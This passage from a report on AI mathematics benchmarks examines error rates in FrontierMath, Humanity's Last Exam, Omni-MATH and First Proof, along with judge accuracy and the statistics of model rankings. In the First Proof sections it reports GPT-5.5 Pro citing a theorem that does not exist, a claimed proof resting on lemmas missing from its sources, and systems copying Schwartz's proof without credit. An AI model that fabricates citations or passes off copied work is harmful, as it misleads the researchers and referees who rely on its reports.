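Most models have a published score on only one version, so the trend is easy to misread. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% in April 2026. *AI co-mathematician* reports that Google's system of the same name solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) on that version, in a blind test that Epoch AI ran. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new Tier 4 in June. Fable 5 is surely a better model than GPT-5.5 Pro, but some of the gap probably comes from the corrections. With errors in 38% of the problems, even a perfect model would have been unlikely to reach 88% on the old version. Scores within the old version can also be hard to compare, because in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could use tenfold,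 after models increasingly reached it, and reran only some recent models.

Stable rankings are also less reassuring for models that score close together. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. One faulty problem can create or erase a lead that small, as the January correction to the checking program could have done. The rankings remained stable after the audit because most of the models were much further apart, which also partly explains why ArXivMath's scores correlate so well with those on Tier 4.

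Scores on version 2 are now close to the maximum. The table shows selected results from Epoch AI's runs between July and October 2026, as LLM Reference lists them, with the best setting for each model.

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.3 |
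| Kimi K3 | 39.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.1 |

The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem in September and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also calls the tier saturated. Tier 4 lasted about fourteen months, although its problems were supposed to last for decades.

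As with ArXivMath, high scores are good evidence that the reference answers are right, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched all 41 private answers. This evidence is not completely independent, because AI models helped to find the errors. If a reviewer had replaced a right answer with a mistake that many models make, those models would get credit for it. Human reviewers checked the flagged problems, so this has probably not happened often.

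A perfect score on problems without errors can still be a poor measure of research ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4 but only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. FrontierMath Erdős is harder partly because it requires Lean proofs under a cost limit, but also because its problems were open. Tier 4 problems require only a final value, which an expert had already worked out for each one.

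### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is another expert-written benchmark, with 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of it by a team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question's statement, reference answer and written solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times to help the experts find suspicious cases.

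Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. For flawed questions that looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and a third group of experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) are still uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because nobody involved had the necessary specialist knowledge.

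Fewer than 73% of the questions had been producing false marks, because some of the revisions changed only the written solution, which markers do not use, and an uncertain question may be sound. The scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole set, a gain of 10 points, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose statement or answer had changed, a gain of 38 points. All of the overall gain should come from the changed questions, so they must make up about 26% of the set (10/38). The same calculation for the other six models in the results table gives between 24% and 29%.

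More than 92% of the mathematics questions that failed the first check had a valid statement, but 37% had a wrong reference answer. One asked for the dimension of a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. The reference formula looked plausible but disagreed with direct calculation for small n, and the correct value is n(n + 1)/2. Reviewers who judge only whether a specialist could understand a question, as the four PhD students did for ResearchMath-14K, would approve nearly all such questions.

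Zhai and colleagues' results support Epoch AI's finding about rankings. All seven models gained between 8 and 12 points, and their order stayed the same, except that the corrections broke a tie between two models. But the top-ranked model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained the least, and sixth-ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most.

All seven models scored between 43% and 52% on the corrected questions, and each did better on them than on the set as a whole. This may be because the experts could correct only questions whose answers they could establish, often with suggestions from models. Questions too hard for anyone on the team went into the uncertain group. An audit can therefore make a benchmark easier as well as more accurate, and this may also have happened when Epoch AI dropped seven problems from Tier 4.

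### Omni-MATH and its judge

Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Experts wrote them for competitions, and software collected them from contest websites and a problem-solving forum. GPT-4o reformatted the problems from the forum.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes Omni-MATH-2, a revised version of Omni-MATH. A PhD-level mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%). The edits range from repairing the typesetting to restoring missing information. The mathematician also marked 247 problems as unsuitable for comparison with a stored answer, including 115 that ask for a proof, 54 that ask for an estimate and 61 that depend on an image.

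The original competitors had all the information they needed, but the collection process introduced most of these faults. One item asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but there is no figure. GPT-5's reply was a request for the figure, which the judge marked wrong because the reference answer is 23. In other cases, the software split a three-part question into separate items, and the later items lacked the information from the first part.

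The 14.6% is not comparable with FrontierMath's 42%, because it includes purely cosmetic edits and because Ballon and colleagues did not systematically check the reference answers. They still found some wrong ones. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, the largest being 3 and 1, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described the complete set of solutions, and one of the two judges marked its answer wrong because it didn't match the list.

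In some of the tests, the models that judged answers were a bigger source of error than the problem statements. Omni-Judge, Omni-MATH's own small marking model, disagreed with GPT-5 mini on 338 of GPT-5's answers to the cleaned problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found that 14 were due to errors in the dataset. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it could not tell when two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected a simplified form of the fraction given as the reference answer.

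The choice of judge changed the ranking, unlike the wrong reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place among five models when GPT-5 mini marked the answers. The two judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. This finding concerns one weak judge, and the newer judges that mark ArXivMath are far more accurate. FrontierMath avoids the problem by using a program to compare answers, although Epoch AI found in January that a program can be faulty too.

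### Expert-written and extracted items

The error rate was 42% for FrontierMath's expert-written problems and 14% for reviewed Lean statements, and 138 reviews of ResearchMath-14K reported five defects. These figures do not show that experts are worse than software at making benchmark items, because the audits were so different. FrontierMath went through a complete review with the help of strong models, while nobody has examined ResearchMath-14K nearly as carefully.

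Epoch AI's second reviews of FrontierMath problems in 2024 suggested an error rate of about 5%, lower than that of Formal Conjectures, but the full audit found a rate more than eight times as high. The early sample came from a smaller version of the benchmark, and its reviewers may have used a different standard for what counts as an error, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A low error rate from a light human review is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound, whether people or machines wrote its problems.

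The advantage of having software take questions from papers is that each reference answer comes with a proof that mathematicians spent months on and put their names to, and that other specialists have a reason to read. The mathematician who wrote a FrontierMath problem worked out the answer only for the test, and almost nobody else will see the solution. However, an extracted question can lose its context, as many of Omni-MATH's did.

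The most direct comparison is with ArXivMath, whose reference answers had only a day of human review. GPT-6.1 Sol matched at least 90% of them in each of three monthly editions. No model could have matched 90% of FrontierMath's original answers without reproducing many of the experts' mistakes. For questions with a single final answer, software working from recent theorems has therefore probably produced fewer wrong reference answers than experts did in their first version. Some of that advantage comes from easier material, because copying a proved result from a paper is less error-prone than inventing a problem and solving it. The experts' problems were easier to repair, though, than thousands of extracted ones would be. Epoch AI released the corrected set a month after announcing the flags, and repaired all but 12 of the 147 faulty problems.

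## First Proof and other small sets judged by mathematicians

The First Proof project ran three batches of ten questions each in 2026, all taken from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had already proved the answers but not published them, and other mathematicians read what the AI systems wrote. FrontierMath's contributors instead invented problems for the test, and a program marked only the final values.

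Because the contributor already has a proof, these problems have no "open" label that could go out of date. The literature may still contain an unnoticed solution.

### From an open experiment to a refereed test

Eleven mathematicians ran the first batch in February and described it in *First Proof* (2026). They published ten questions, gave everyone a week to try them, and then released their own proofs, each at most five pages long. They did not grade the attempts, so this batch has no official scores. They also could not verify that the AI systems had worked alone. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts".

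*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June batch, for which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received the ten questions once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help, using only publicly available models. The contributors' proofs were at most eight pages long, and an outside expert refereed each one before the test.

The contributors also tried their questions on several models, under an agreement that the model providers would keep no data. The organisers dropped two questions because the answers followed quickly from published results, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. This screening may have put Princeton's system at a disadvantage. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the screening models, so the test contained only questions that its base model had already failed. The other three systems relied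 on GPT-5.5 Pro. The contributors could not try that model because it was not available without data retention, but they did try the ordinary GPT-5.5.

Thirty experts, three for each question, met at Harvard for two days to read the anonymised answers. Two or three of them refereed each answer, and the editors then chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two count as a pass. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review.

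| System in June | Main model | Questions passed | Total | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one prompt per question | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and two of the others are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. UCLA's harness passed the same questions as the model alone but cost 41 times as much.

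These totals are uncertain by about one question. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Question 6 because OpenAI's servers returned errors, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have passed. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives ProofCouncil a total of "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro four or five, because some answers fell on the border between minor and major revisions.

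### What a proof shows that an answer cannot

Four of the June questions had yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.5 Pro apparently answered all four correctly, but the referees accepted only two of its proofs. In one of the rejected proofs, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, the model cited a theorem as if it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. This distinction was the hard part of the question, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

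In Question 3, a model can go wrong even with an answer that may well be right. Suppose several independent coins each come up heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? For p = 0.4 and three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more coins come up heads, which has probability 0.352, so 0.4 fails. Mathematicians suspect that every p up to 1/3 works, but the contributors could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

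GPT-5.5 Pro submitted a supposed proof of the inequality for the whole suspected range. It depended on two lemmas that do not appear in the papers it cited, and the referees rejected it. ProofCouncil proved much less. It showed that the inequality holds when p is 1/k, or 2/k with k at least 6, and fails when p is between 1/3 and 1, except at 1/2. The referees accepted this as correct and new. A test with stored answers could not have included the question, because nobody knows the full answer. An LLM judge given the suspected range as its reference would have scored the rejected submission higher.

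Reading the proof can also reveal where an argument came from. In Question 2, Richard Schwartz asked for a variant of his own theorem on paper Möbius bands, which had been an open conjecture for almost 50 years before he proved it. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof. Some of their solutions kept his terminology and labels without crediting him for the argument, which Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have treated as plagiarism. The passes are still evidence of ability, because the systems had to recognise that the paper was relevant and adapt its proof to a different kind of map. But Schwartz needed a different ability to prove the original theorem, and a mark for the final answer would not distinguish the two.

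On Question 4, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the question, and deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem; the model had invented one that stated the result to be proved.

The contributors recorded in advance how long their own proofs had taken, but these times did not reliably predict which questions the systems could solve. Question 6 took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it essentially without flaws. No system made substantial progress on Question 4, which Guth estimated had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time. Ten questions are too few to show what explains the difference.

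### The October batch

For the third batch, the organisers accepted questions with human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), they ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each and without human input. Thirty reviewers then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. This time they gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution (credit for earlier work).

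They also penalised wrong answers. An incorrect proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). The penalty reflects the time reviewers lose on convincing but wrong proofs. A system passed a question if its average correctness mark was at least 0.5, which allowed for small, easily repaired errors.

| System in October | Main model or models | Questions passed |
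|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one prompt per question | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten questions was solved by at least one system. The ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, a difference of about $926 for each of the harness's two extra passes. Humanize, the first entrant built on an open-weight model, cost about $2,000, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

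The other two marks, for citations and exposition, were lower. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, so those would have been the highest possible scores if a pass had also required adequate citations. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition, though four received full marks. Separate marks are an improvement on June, when a correct proof with bad citations counted as a pass and the citation problems appeared only in the reports.

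The new penalty does not affect the count of passes, however, so a system that submits ten wrong proofs scores the same as one that submits nothing. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Siege left some questions unanswered. Siege passed one fewer question than MerLean, but it may have wasted less of the reviewers' time, and ranking by average mark could reverse their order.

### How many questions separate the systems

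In October, first place led second by two questions, second led third by three, third led fourth by one, and fourth led last place by three.

Only questions that one system passes and the other fails help to rank the two. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra must have differed on either two questions, both won by ProofCouncil, or four, of which it won three. If each of these questions had been equally likely to go either way, ProofCouncil would have led by at least this much between a quarter and a third of the time. To rule out chance by the usual 5% standard, two systems must differ on at least six questions, all in the same direction. No neighbouring pair in the October ranking comes close to this. The ten questions do show that ProofCouncil is better than Humanize, since it won all nine questions on which they differed, which is very unlikely to be luck.

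The scores are just as imprecise. If a system gets seven of ten questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar questions is about 35% to 93%. If it gets nine right, the interval is about 56% to nearly 100%.

The top three entrants also share a model, GPT-6 Astra. It came first inside ProofCouncil, second on its own and third inside MerLean, so the order at the top mostly compares the software built around it. Each entrant had only one run, so it is hard to say whether MerLean's harness made the model worse or its lower rank was due to chance.

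First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more questions than in June. It counts seven solved questions for ProofCouncil in June, but the published verdicts show six. Other benchmarks leave little doubt that GPT-6 Astra is stronger than GPT-5.5 Pro, but this comparison adds little evidence. If both models could solve 60% of such questions, a gain of two or more would occur by chance about one time in four. The questions and marking rules had also changed, which is why *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the batches into one success rate.

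### FrontierMath: Open Problems and its checking programs

For Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians propose problems that they and others have failed to solve. Each problem comes with its own program for checking solutions, so no expert has to read failed attempts. The set began with 14 problems. According to Epoch AI, it had 50 by the end of July 2026, three of which AI had solved.

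The problem of finding a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows suits this approach well because a program needs only to confirm that the two rows in each of the 222,778 pairs match in exactly half their places. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, however, the program runs the model's method on selected large numbers, which gives strong evidence but not a proof.

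Checking programs can be wrong too. On 31 July, Epoch AI removed two problems because the programs that checked answers to them could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One problem asked for a surface with many singularities (points where it is not smooth), and the other for a method to decide whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. The knot problem had been an example of the highest level of significance when the set was launched. A checker that rejects correct solutions is especially hard to notice in a set like this, because people already expect the models to fail.

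Some of the remaining problems may have no solution that a program could accept, because the required object may not exist or may be too large to check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the estimate that 10–40% are unsolvable comes from rough guesses about each problem. In a set of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and mathematicians disagree about whether the conjecture is true. A failure is therefore much less informative than in First Proof, where every question has a proof of known length. Epoch AI gives no percentage scores, and it retires each problem once someone solves it.

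Three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, form the editorial board and review the problems for significance. There are four levels, defined mostly by who would care about a solution:

- Moderately interesting: the problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has connections to broader questions.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this standard.
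- Major advance: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take the trouble to understand the outline.
- Breakthrough: a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it.

When several levels seem plausible, Epoch AI chooses the lower one. This addresses the main weakness of OEIS Open, where most conjectures had no recorded attempts at a solution. But Epoch AI has also had to correct its judgements of significance. It removed one problem in March because no solution would have been publishable by itself, and another in July because, in hindsight, it fell below the minimum standard. The first problem that AI solved, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, was a conjecture from a 2019 paper, which would be too recent for the current lowest level.

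A checking program also cannot show who had the decisive idea. In August, mathematicians working with AI solved a famous problem about the symmetry group M₂₃, and one of them said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first credited the humans, but in September it added a third label, "human + AI", for cases like this.

The method also restricts the kind of mathematics in the set. Romik points out in Epoch AI's editorial commentary that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have qualified, since a program can check a counterexample, but a proof would not. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this restriction by requiring Lean proofs.

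### What an expert's mark costs

In *IMProofBench*, the mathematician who wrote each problem also marks the answers. This takes less work than having graders learn an unfamiliar problem, but no one independently checks the marks. The benchmark has 39 problems, which other mathematicians reviewed and the organisers keep private. In its published results, from 2025, GPT-5 solved 22% and Grok-4 solved 19%. That gap is about one problem, so the results do not establish which model was better. Both models are now far behind the best, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

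First Proof takes much more expert time than ArXivMath. Thirty reviewers working for two days make 60 working days, or six for each question, not counting the time spent writing and refereeing the human proofs. ArXivMath's reviewers check about 50 questions in one day, and anyone can then test any number of models on them without further expert review. In First Proof, experts must read ten more proofs for each new system. A test needs about 320 questions to measure a 70% success rate to within five percentage points, which at six days each would take more than 1,900 working days of refereeing. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* is right that First Proof's size and manual grading make it unsuitable for quick, large-scale comparisons.

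Language models cannot yet safely replace the referees. *QEDBench* (2026) compared automatic and human marks on university-level proofs and found that four of the automatic judges gave marks that were too high by an average of 0.18 to 0.36, on a scale where human markers gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. Research proofs are harder to judge, and errors like the one in the heat-equation proof are easy to miss.

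Without referees, a published batch is also much less useful for testing later systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a harness solved nine of the October questions, the same number as ProofCouncil. But separate software sessions graded the harness by comparing what it had recorded with the contributors' statements and summaries of the referee reports. Agreement with a known conclusion is weaker evidence than a pass from two experts who have read the proof.

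But besides passing or failing a proof, referees identify any faulty step and judge whether it can be repaired, and other researchers can reuse their reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested automatic graders on 16 of the June proofs, 13 of them flawed, using the 24 errors that referees had found. If such graders become reliable, the reports from ten questions could help to mark thousands of others, which no set of final answers could do.

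## How much each kind of error changes a score

Few benchmark makers can spend six days of expert work on each question, as First Proof did, so most of them release some faulty items. How much these items change a model's score depends on how many there are, what kind of error they contain and how strong the model is.

For a test that marks final answers, let e be the share of items with a wrong reference answer. Let a be the model's accuracy on the sound items, and g the rate at which its response matches a wrong reference answer. Then:

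score = (1 − e)a + eg

Suppose 10 of 100 items have wrong reference answers, and a model solves 60% of the other 90 and has a 2% chance of matching each wrong answer. Its expected score is 54.2%, with 54 points from the 90 correct items and 0.2 from the other 10. A model that made no mathematical mistakes would never match a wrong answer, so it would score exactly 90%. In general, if a fraction e of the reference answers are wrong, a model can score above 1 − e only by matching some of those wrong answers.

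The table assumes that g is zero, which is close to the truth when the answers are hard to guess.

| Accuracy on sound items | Score if 10% of reference answers are wrong | Score if 40% are wrong | Faulty items as a share of failures (10% case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 30% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| 60% | 54% | 36% | 22% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 57% | 69% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 100% |

The loss is e(a − g), so it grows with the model's ability. With 10% of the reference answers wrong, the weakest model in the table loses half a point, less than one item is worth on most tests, while a model with 95% accuracy loses 9.5 points.

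Errors also make improvement near the top of the scale look smaller. A model with 98% accuracy on items with correct reference answers fails a fifth as often as one with 90%. If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, the two models score 88.2% and 81%, and the better one appears to fail about three-fifths as often as the other.

### The formula and FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's corrections to Tier 4 make it possible to compare the formula with real scores. It corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which shrank the private set from 48 to 41. So at least 29 of the remaining 41 private problems stayed the same.

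OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old version, which is 17 of the 48 problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored about 75% on the new version, which is 30 or 31 of the 41 problems. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 13 or 14 more problems on the new version, although it has seven fewer.

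The corrections cannot explain the whole increase. Even if the model had solved all 12 corrected problems and kept its 17 earlier solutions, it would have reached only 29. It must therefore have solved at least one or two unchanged problems that it had failed before.

The formula predicts an even smaller rise. If all 17 problems that GPT-5.5 originally solved were sound, it solved 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate, its total would be 24 of 41.

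One likely reason for the shortfall is that the corrected problems were easier for GPT-5.5 than the unchanged ones. The audit relied partly on AI models, so it probably found errors most easily in problems that models could already solve.

Chance also affects which problems a model solves. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on the old Tier 4 twice, and it solved six problems each time but eight different problems in total. A rerun is as likely to lose solutions as to gain them, so chance is a poor explanation for a gain of six or seven problems beyond the prediction. A change in test conditions is a more plausible explanation. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI ran every model on the new version at maximum reasoning effort, and the earlier score may come from a lower setting.

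The corrections changed the score of GPT-5 Pro, a weaker model, much less. It had solved seven of the 48 problems, and its score on the new version, as listed by LLM Reference, amounts to eight of 41, while the formula predicts ten. GPT-5 Pro gained one problem and GPT-5.5 gained at least 13, so the size of the correction for one model does not reliably predict the size for another.

### Errors that raise scores

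The same formula describes false "open" labels if e is the share of supposedly open problems that somebody had already solved, a is the model's success rate on the truly open ones, and g is the rate at which it finds or reproduces the known solutions. Here g may be large, whereas for wrong reference answers it is close to zero.

If 2% of the problems labeled open have already been solved, a model that solves 1% of the truly open problems and half of the others scores just under 2%. About half of its apparent discoveries are known results. For a model that solves 40% of the truly open problems and half of the others, only about one success in forty is a known result. False labels therefore distort the scores of weak models most, while wrong reference answers most distort those of strong models. Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems fits this pattern, since it solved few problems and most of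 its meaningful answers were already known.

A faulty formal statement can lower or raise a score. Suppose a test has 100 Lean statements and accepts only proofs. Four statements are unprovable as written, and another three are so weak that every model proves them. A model with accuracy a on the other 93 then scores 0.93a + 3%.

If a is 5%, the defects raise the score to 7.7%, an increase of more than half. They lower it to 91.4% if a is 95%, and have no net effect when a is about 43%. If the test also accepts disproofs, and the four unprovable statements are easy to refute, the score becomes 0.93a + 7%, which is higher than a for every model that isn't perfect.

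How testers count successes also affects the score, even when every proof is correct. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Lean statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom traced these statements to seven problems and found that the prover had unambiguously resolved four. A fifth counts as solved under one possible meaning of "density". The other two remain open, though the prover settled some parts or a variant. The count of nine statements is therefore about twice the number of problems fully solved.

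### When errors change the ranking

If two models match wrong reference answers equally often, the errors shrink the gap between them by a factor of 1 − e, where e is the share of reference answers that are wrong, but do not reverse it. With 40% of the answers wrong, a ten-point lead becomes a six-point lead. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the rankings on the corrected FrontierMath were similar to the old ones.

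Chance can still reverse a smaller lead more easily than a larger one. The old Tier 4 had 48 private problems, but only about 29 of them could distinguish between the models. A test maker who calculates the margin of error from all 48 will be too confident in the ranking.

Errors that affect only one model are more dangerous. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the old Tier 4, eight of the model's 48 attempts ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally had to mark such attempts as incorrect. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts failed for similar reasons. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine problems, for a score of 19%, and one more solution would have added two percentage points. A benchmark with no errors in its problems would have had the same fault, and the final scores don't show it.

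Contamination can reverse a ranking even when every item is correct. Suppose one model solves 70% of the problems by its own reasoning and another solves 60%, but the second has memorised the solutions to a random quarter of them. It gets those right and 60% of the rest, so it also scores 70%. If it had memorised any more, it would rank first. Near the top of the scale, a model that would otherwise score 90% can match one at 92% by memorising a random fifth of the solutions, or one at 91% by memorising a tenth.

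Wrong reference answers can help expose memorisation, because a model that has memorised the stored answers will reproduce the wrong ones, and its score may rise above 1 − e. On the old Tier 4, that limit was about 60%. A Google system scored 48% on that version, which gives no sign of memorisation. However, a model that had seen only a few of the answers would also stay below the limit.

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer can see and problems it cannot. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the other 20. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, so neither result suggests memorised solutions.

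But the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty or in their share of errors, and either difference could hide a small advantage from access. Testers can allow for this by running other companies' models on both groups. If Claude and Gemini also do much worse on the 28, those problems are harder or more often faulty. If OpenAI's models show a smaller drop, access may have helped them.

### What a sample of expert checks can establish

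Son and colleagues report that five of 138 reviews of ResearchMath-14K, or 3.6%, found specific defects. If the reviewed problems were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 1.6% to 8.2%, or roughly 220 to 1,150 defective statements in the full set of 14,056. But the reviewers chose their own problems, so the true rate could lie outside that range.

A random sample with no errors also puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If 5% of the items in a large set were faulty, the chance that 60 random checks would all come out clean is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Sixty clean checks therefore rule out an error rate above about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

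Estimating a rate precisely takes more work. For an expected error rate p and a margin of error m, the number of checks is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If p is 10% and m is three percentage points, n is 385. At the $26 per review that Son and colleagues paid, 385 checks would cost about $10,000, compared with $1,560 for 60. Checking a reference answer or searching the literature for an earlier solution would take longer and cost more.

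Large collections can check a smaller share of their problems, because the necessary sample grows much more slowly than the set. For a set as large as ResearchMath-14K, 374 checks are enough, fewer than 3% of its problems. A benchmark of 350 problems needs 184 checks for the same precision, and one of 50 needs 45, so its makers may as well check all 50.

Estimating the share of wrong reference answers to within three points still leaves some doubt about a model's ability. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test where experts estimate that 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and the true share is between 7% and 13%. The model's accuracy on the sound items is then between 86% and 92%. The test may rank two models a few points apart correctly, but it can't establish exactly how good either one is.

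These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every faulty item. Epoch AI's early second reviews of FrontierMath suggested errors in about one problem in twenty, while the later audit found them in 42%. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because if 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of just 20 would contain at most one faulty problem less than once in 3,000 tries. If both reviews used the same standard on similar problems, the early reviewers caught about one error in eight. More reviews of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

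Two independent reviews of the same items give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten errors and another finds eight, with four in common. The second reviewer caught four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer caught 40% of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they both missed about six. The number missed is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

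Reviewers can repair a benchmark more efficiently by checking the items that a strong model fails than by checking items at random. If 30 of 300 items have wrong reference answers that cannot be guessed, a model with 95% accuracy on the other 270 will fail about 44 items, including all 30 faulty ones. A random sample of 44 items would contain only four or five faulty ones on average.

This shortcut misses any wrong answer that the model also gives, and the 44 items are weak evidence of the error rate of the whole set. For Lean benchmarks, the reviewer should instead start with the successes that took the least work.

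### How fast "open" labels expire

An expert can confirm only that a problem is open on the day of the check. The table compares how quickly people and AI systems solved problems in several collections after those problems were listed as open. The monthly figures are simple averages.

| Collection | Listed as open | Later solved or relabelled | Period | Share per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's Erdős site | about 700 | 111 | January 2024 to August 2025 | 0.8% |
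| Bloom's Erdős site | 652 | 7 to 11 | 1 September to 17 October 2026 | 0.7–1.1% |
| Formal Conjectures, random open set | 100 | about 14 | at most May 2025 to December 2026 | at least 0.7% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 14, rising to 50 | 3 | January to July 2026 | 1–4% |
| OEIS Open | 448 | at least 116 | 21 May to 24 August 2026 | at least 8% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 17 | August to 29 October 2026 | 8–13% |

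Quanta Magazine reports the count of 111 and adds that some of those problems had been solved years earlier, so the first row mixes new solutions with old ones that people had only just noticed. The second row starts from Epoch AI's count of 652 open problems and is probably too low, because the site takes time to record solutions.

The OEIS Open row starts after Google DeepMind published proofs of 44 of the 492 conjectures, and ends on the day Adamczewski announced the new results to the encyclopedia's contributors. By then, language models had settled 160 of the conjectures, at most 44 of which were already known. A few of the 160 may be solutions to misformalised statements. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI says all 68 problems were open in August but doesn't give the day, so the table shows a range.

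Labels in the two fastest collections, OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős, expired roughly ten times as quickly as those on Bloom's site. In both collections, somebody ran strong AI systems on every problem. The problems themselves cannot explain the speed, because OEIS Open consists largely of neglected conjectures and FrontierMath Erdős of famous ones. How quickly a label expires therefore seems to depend more on who is trying the problem, and with what budget, than on how long it has been open.

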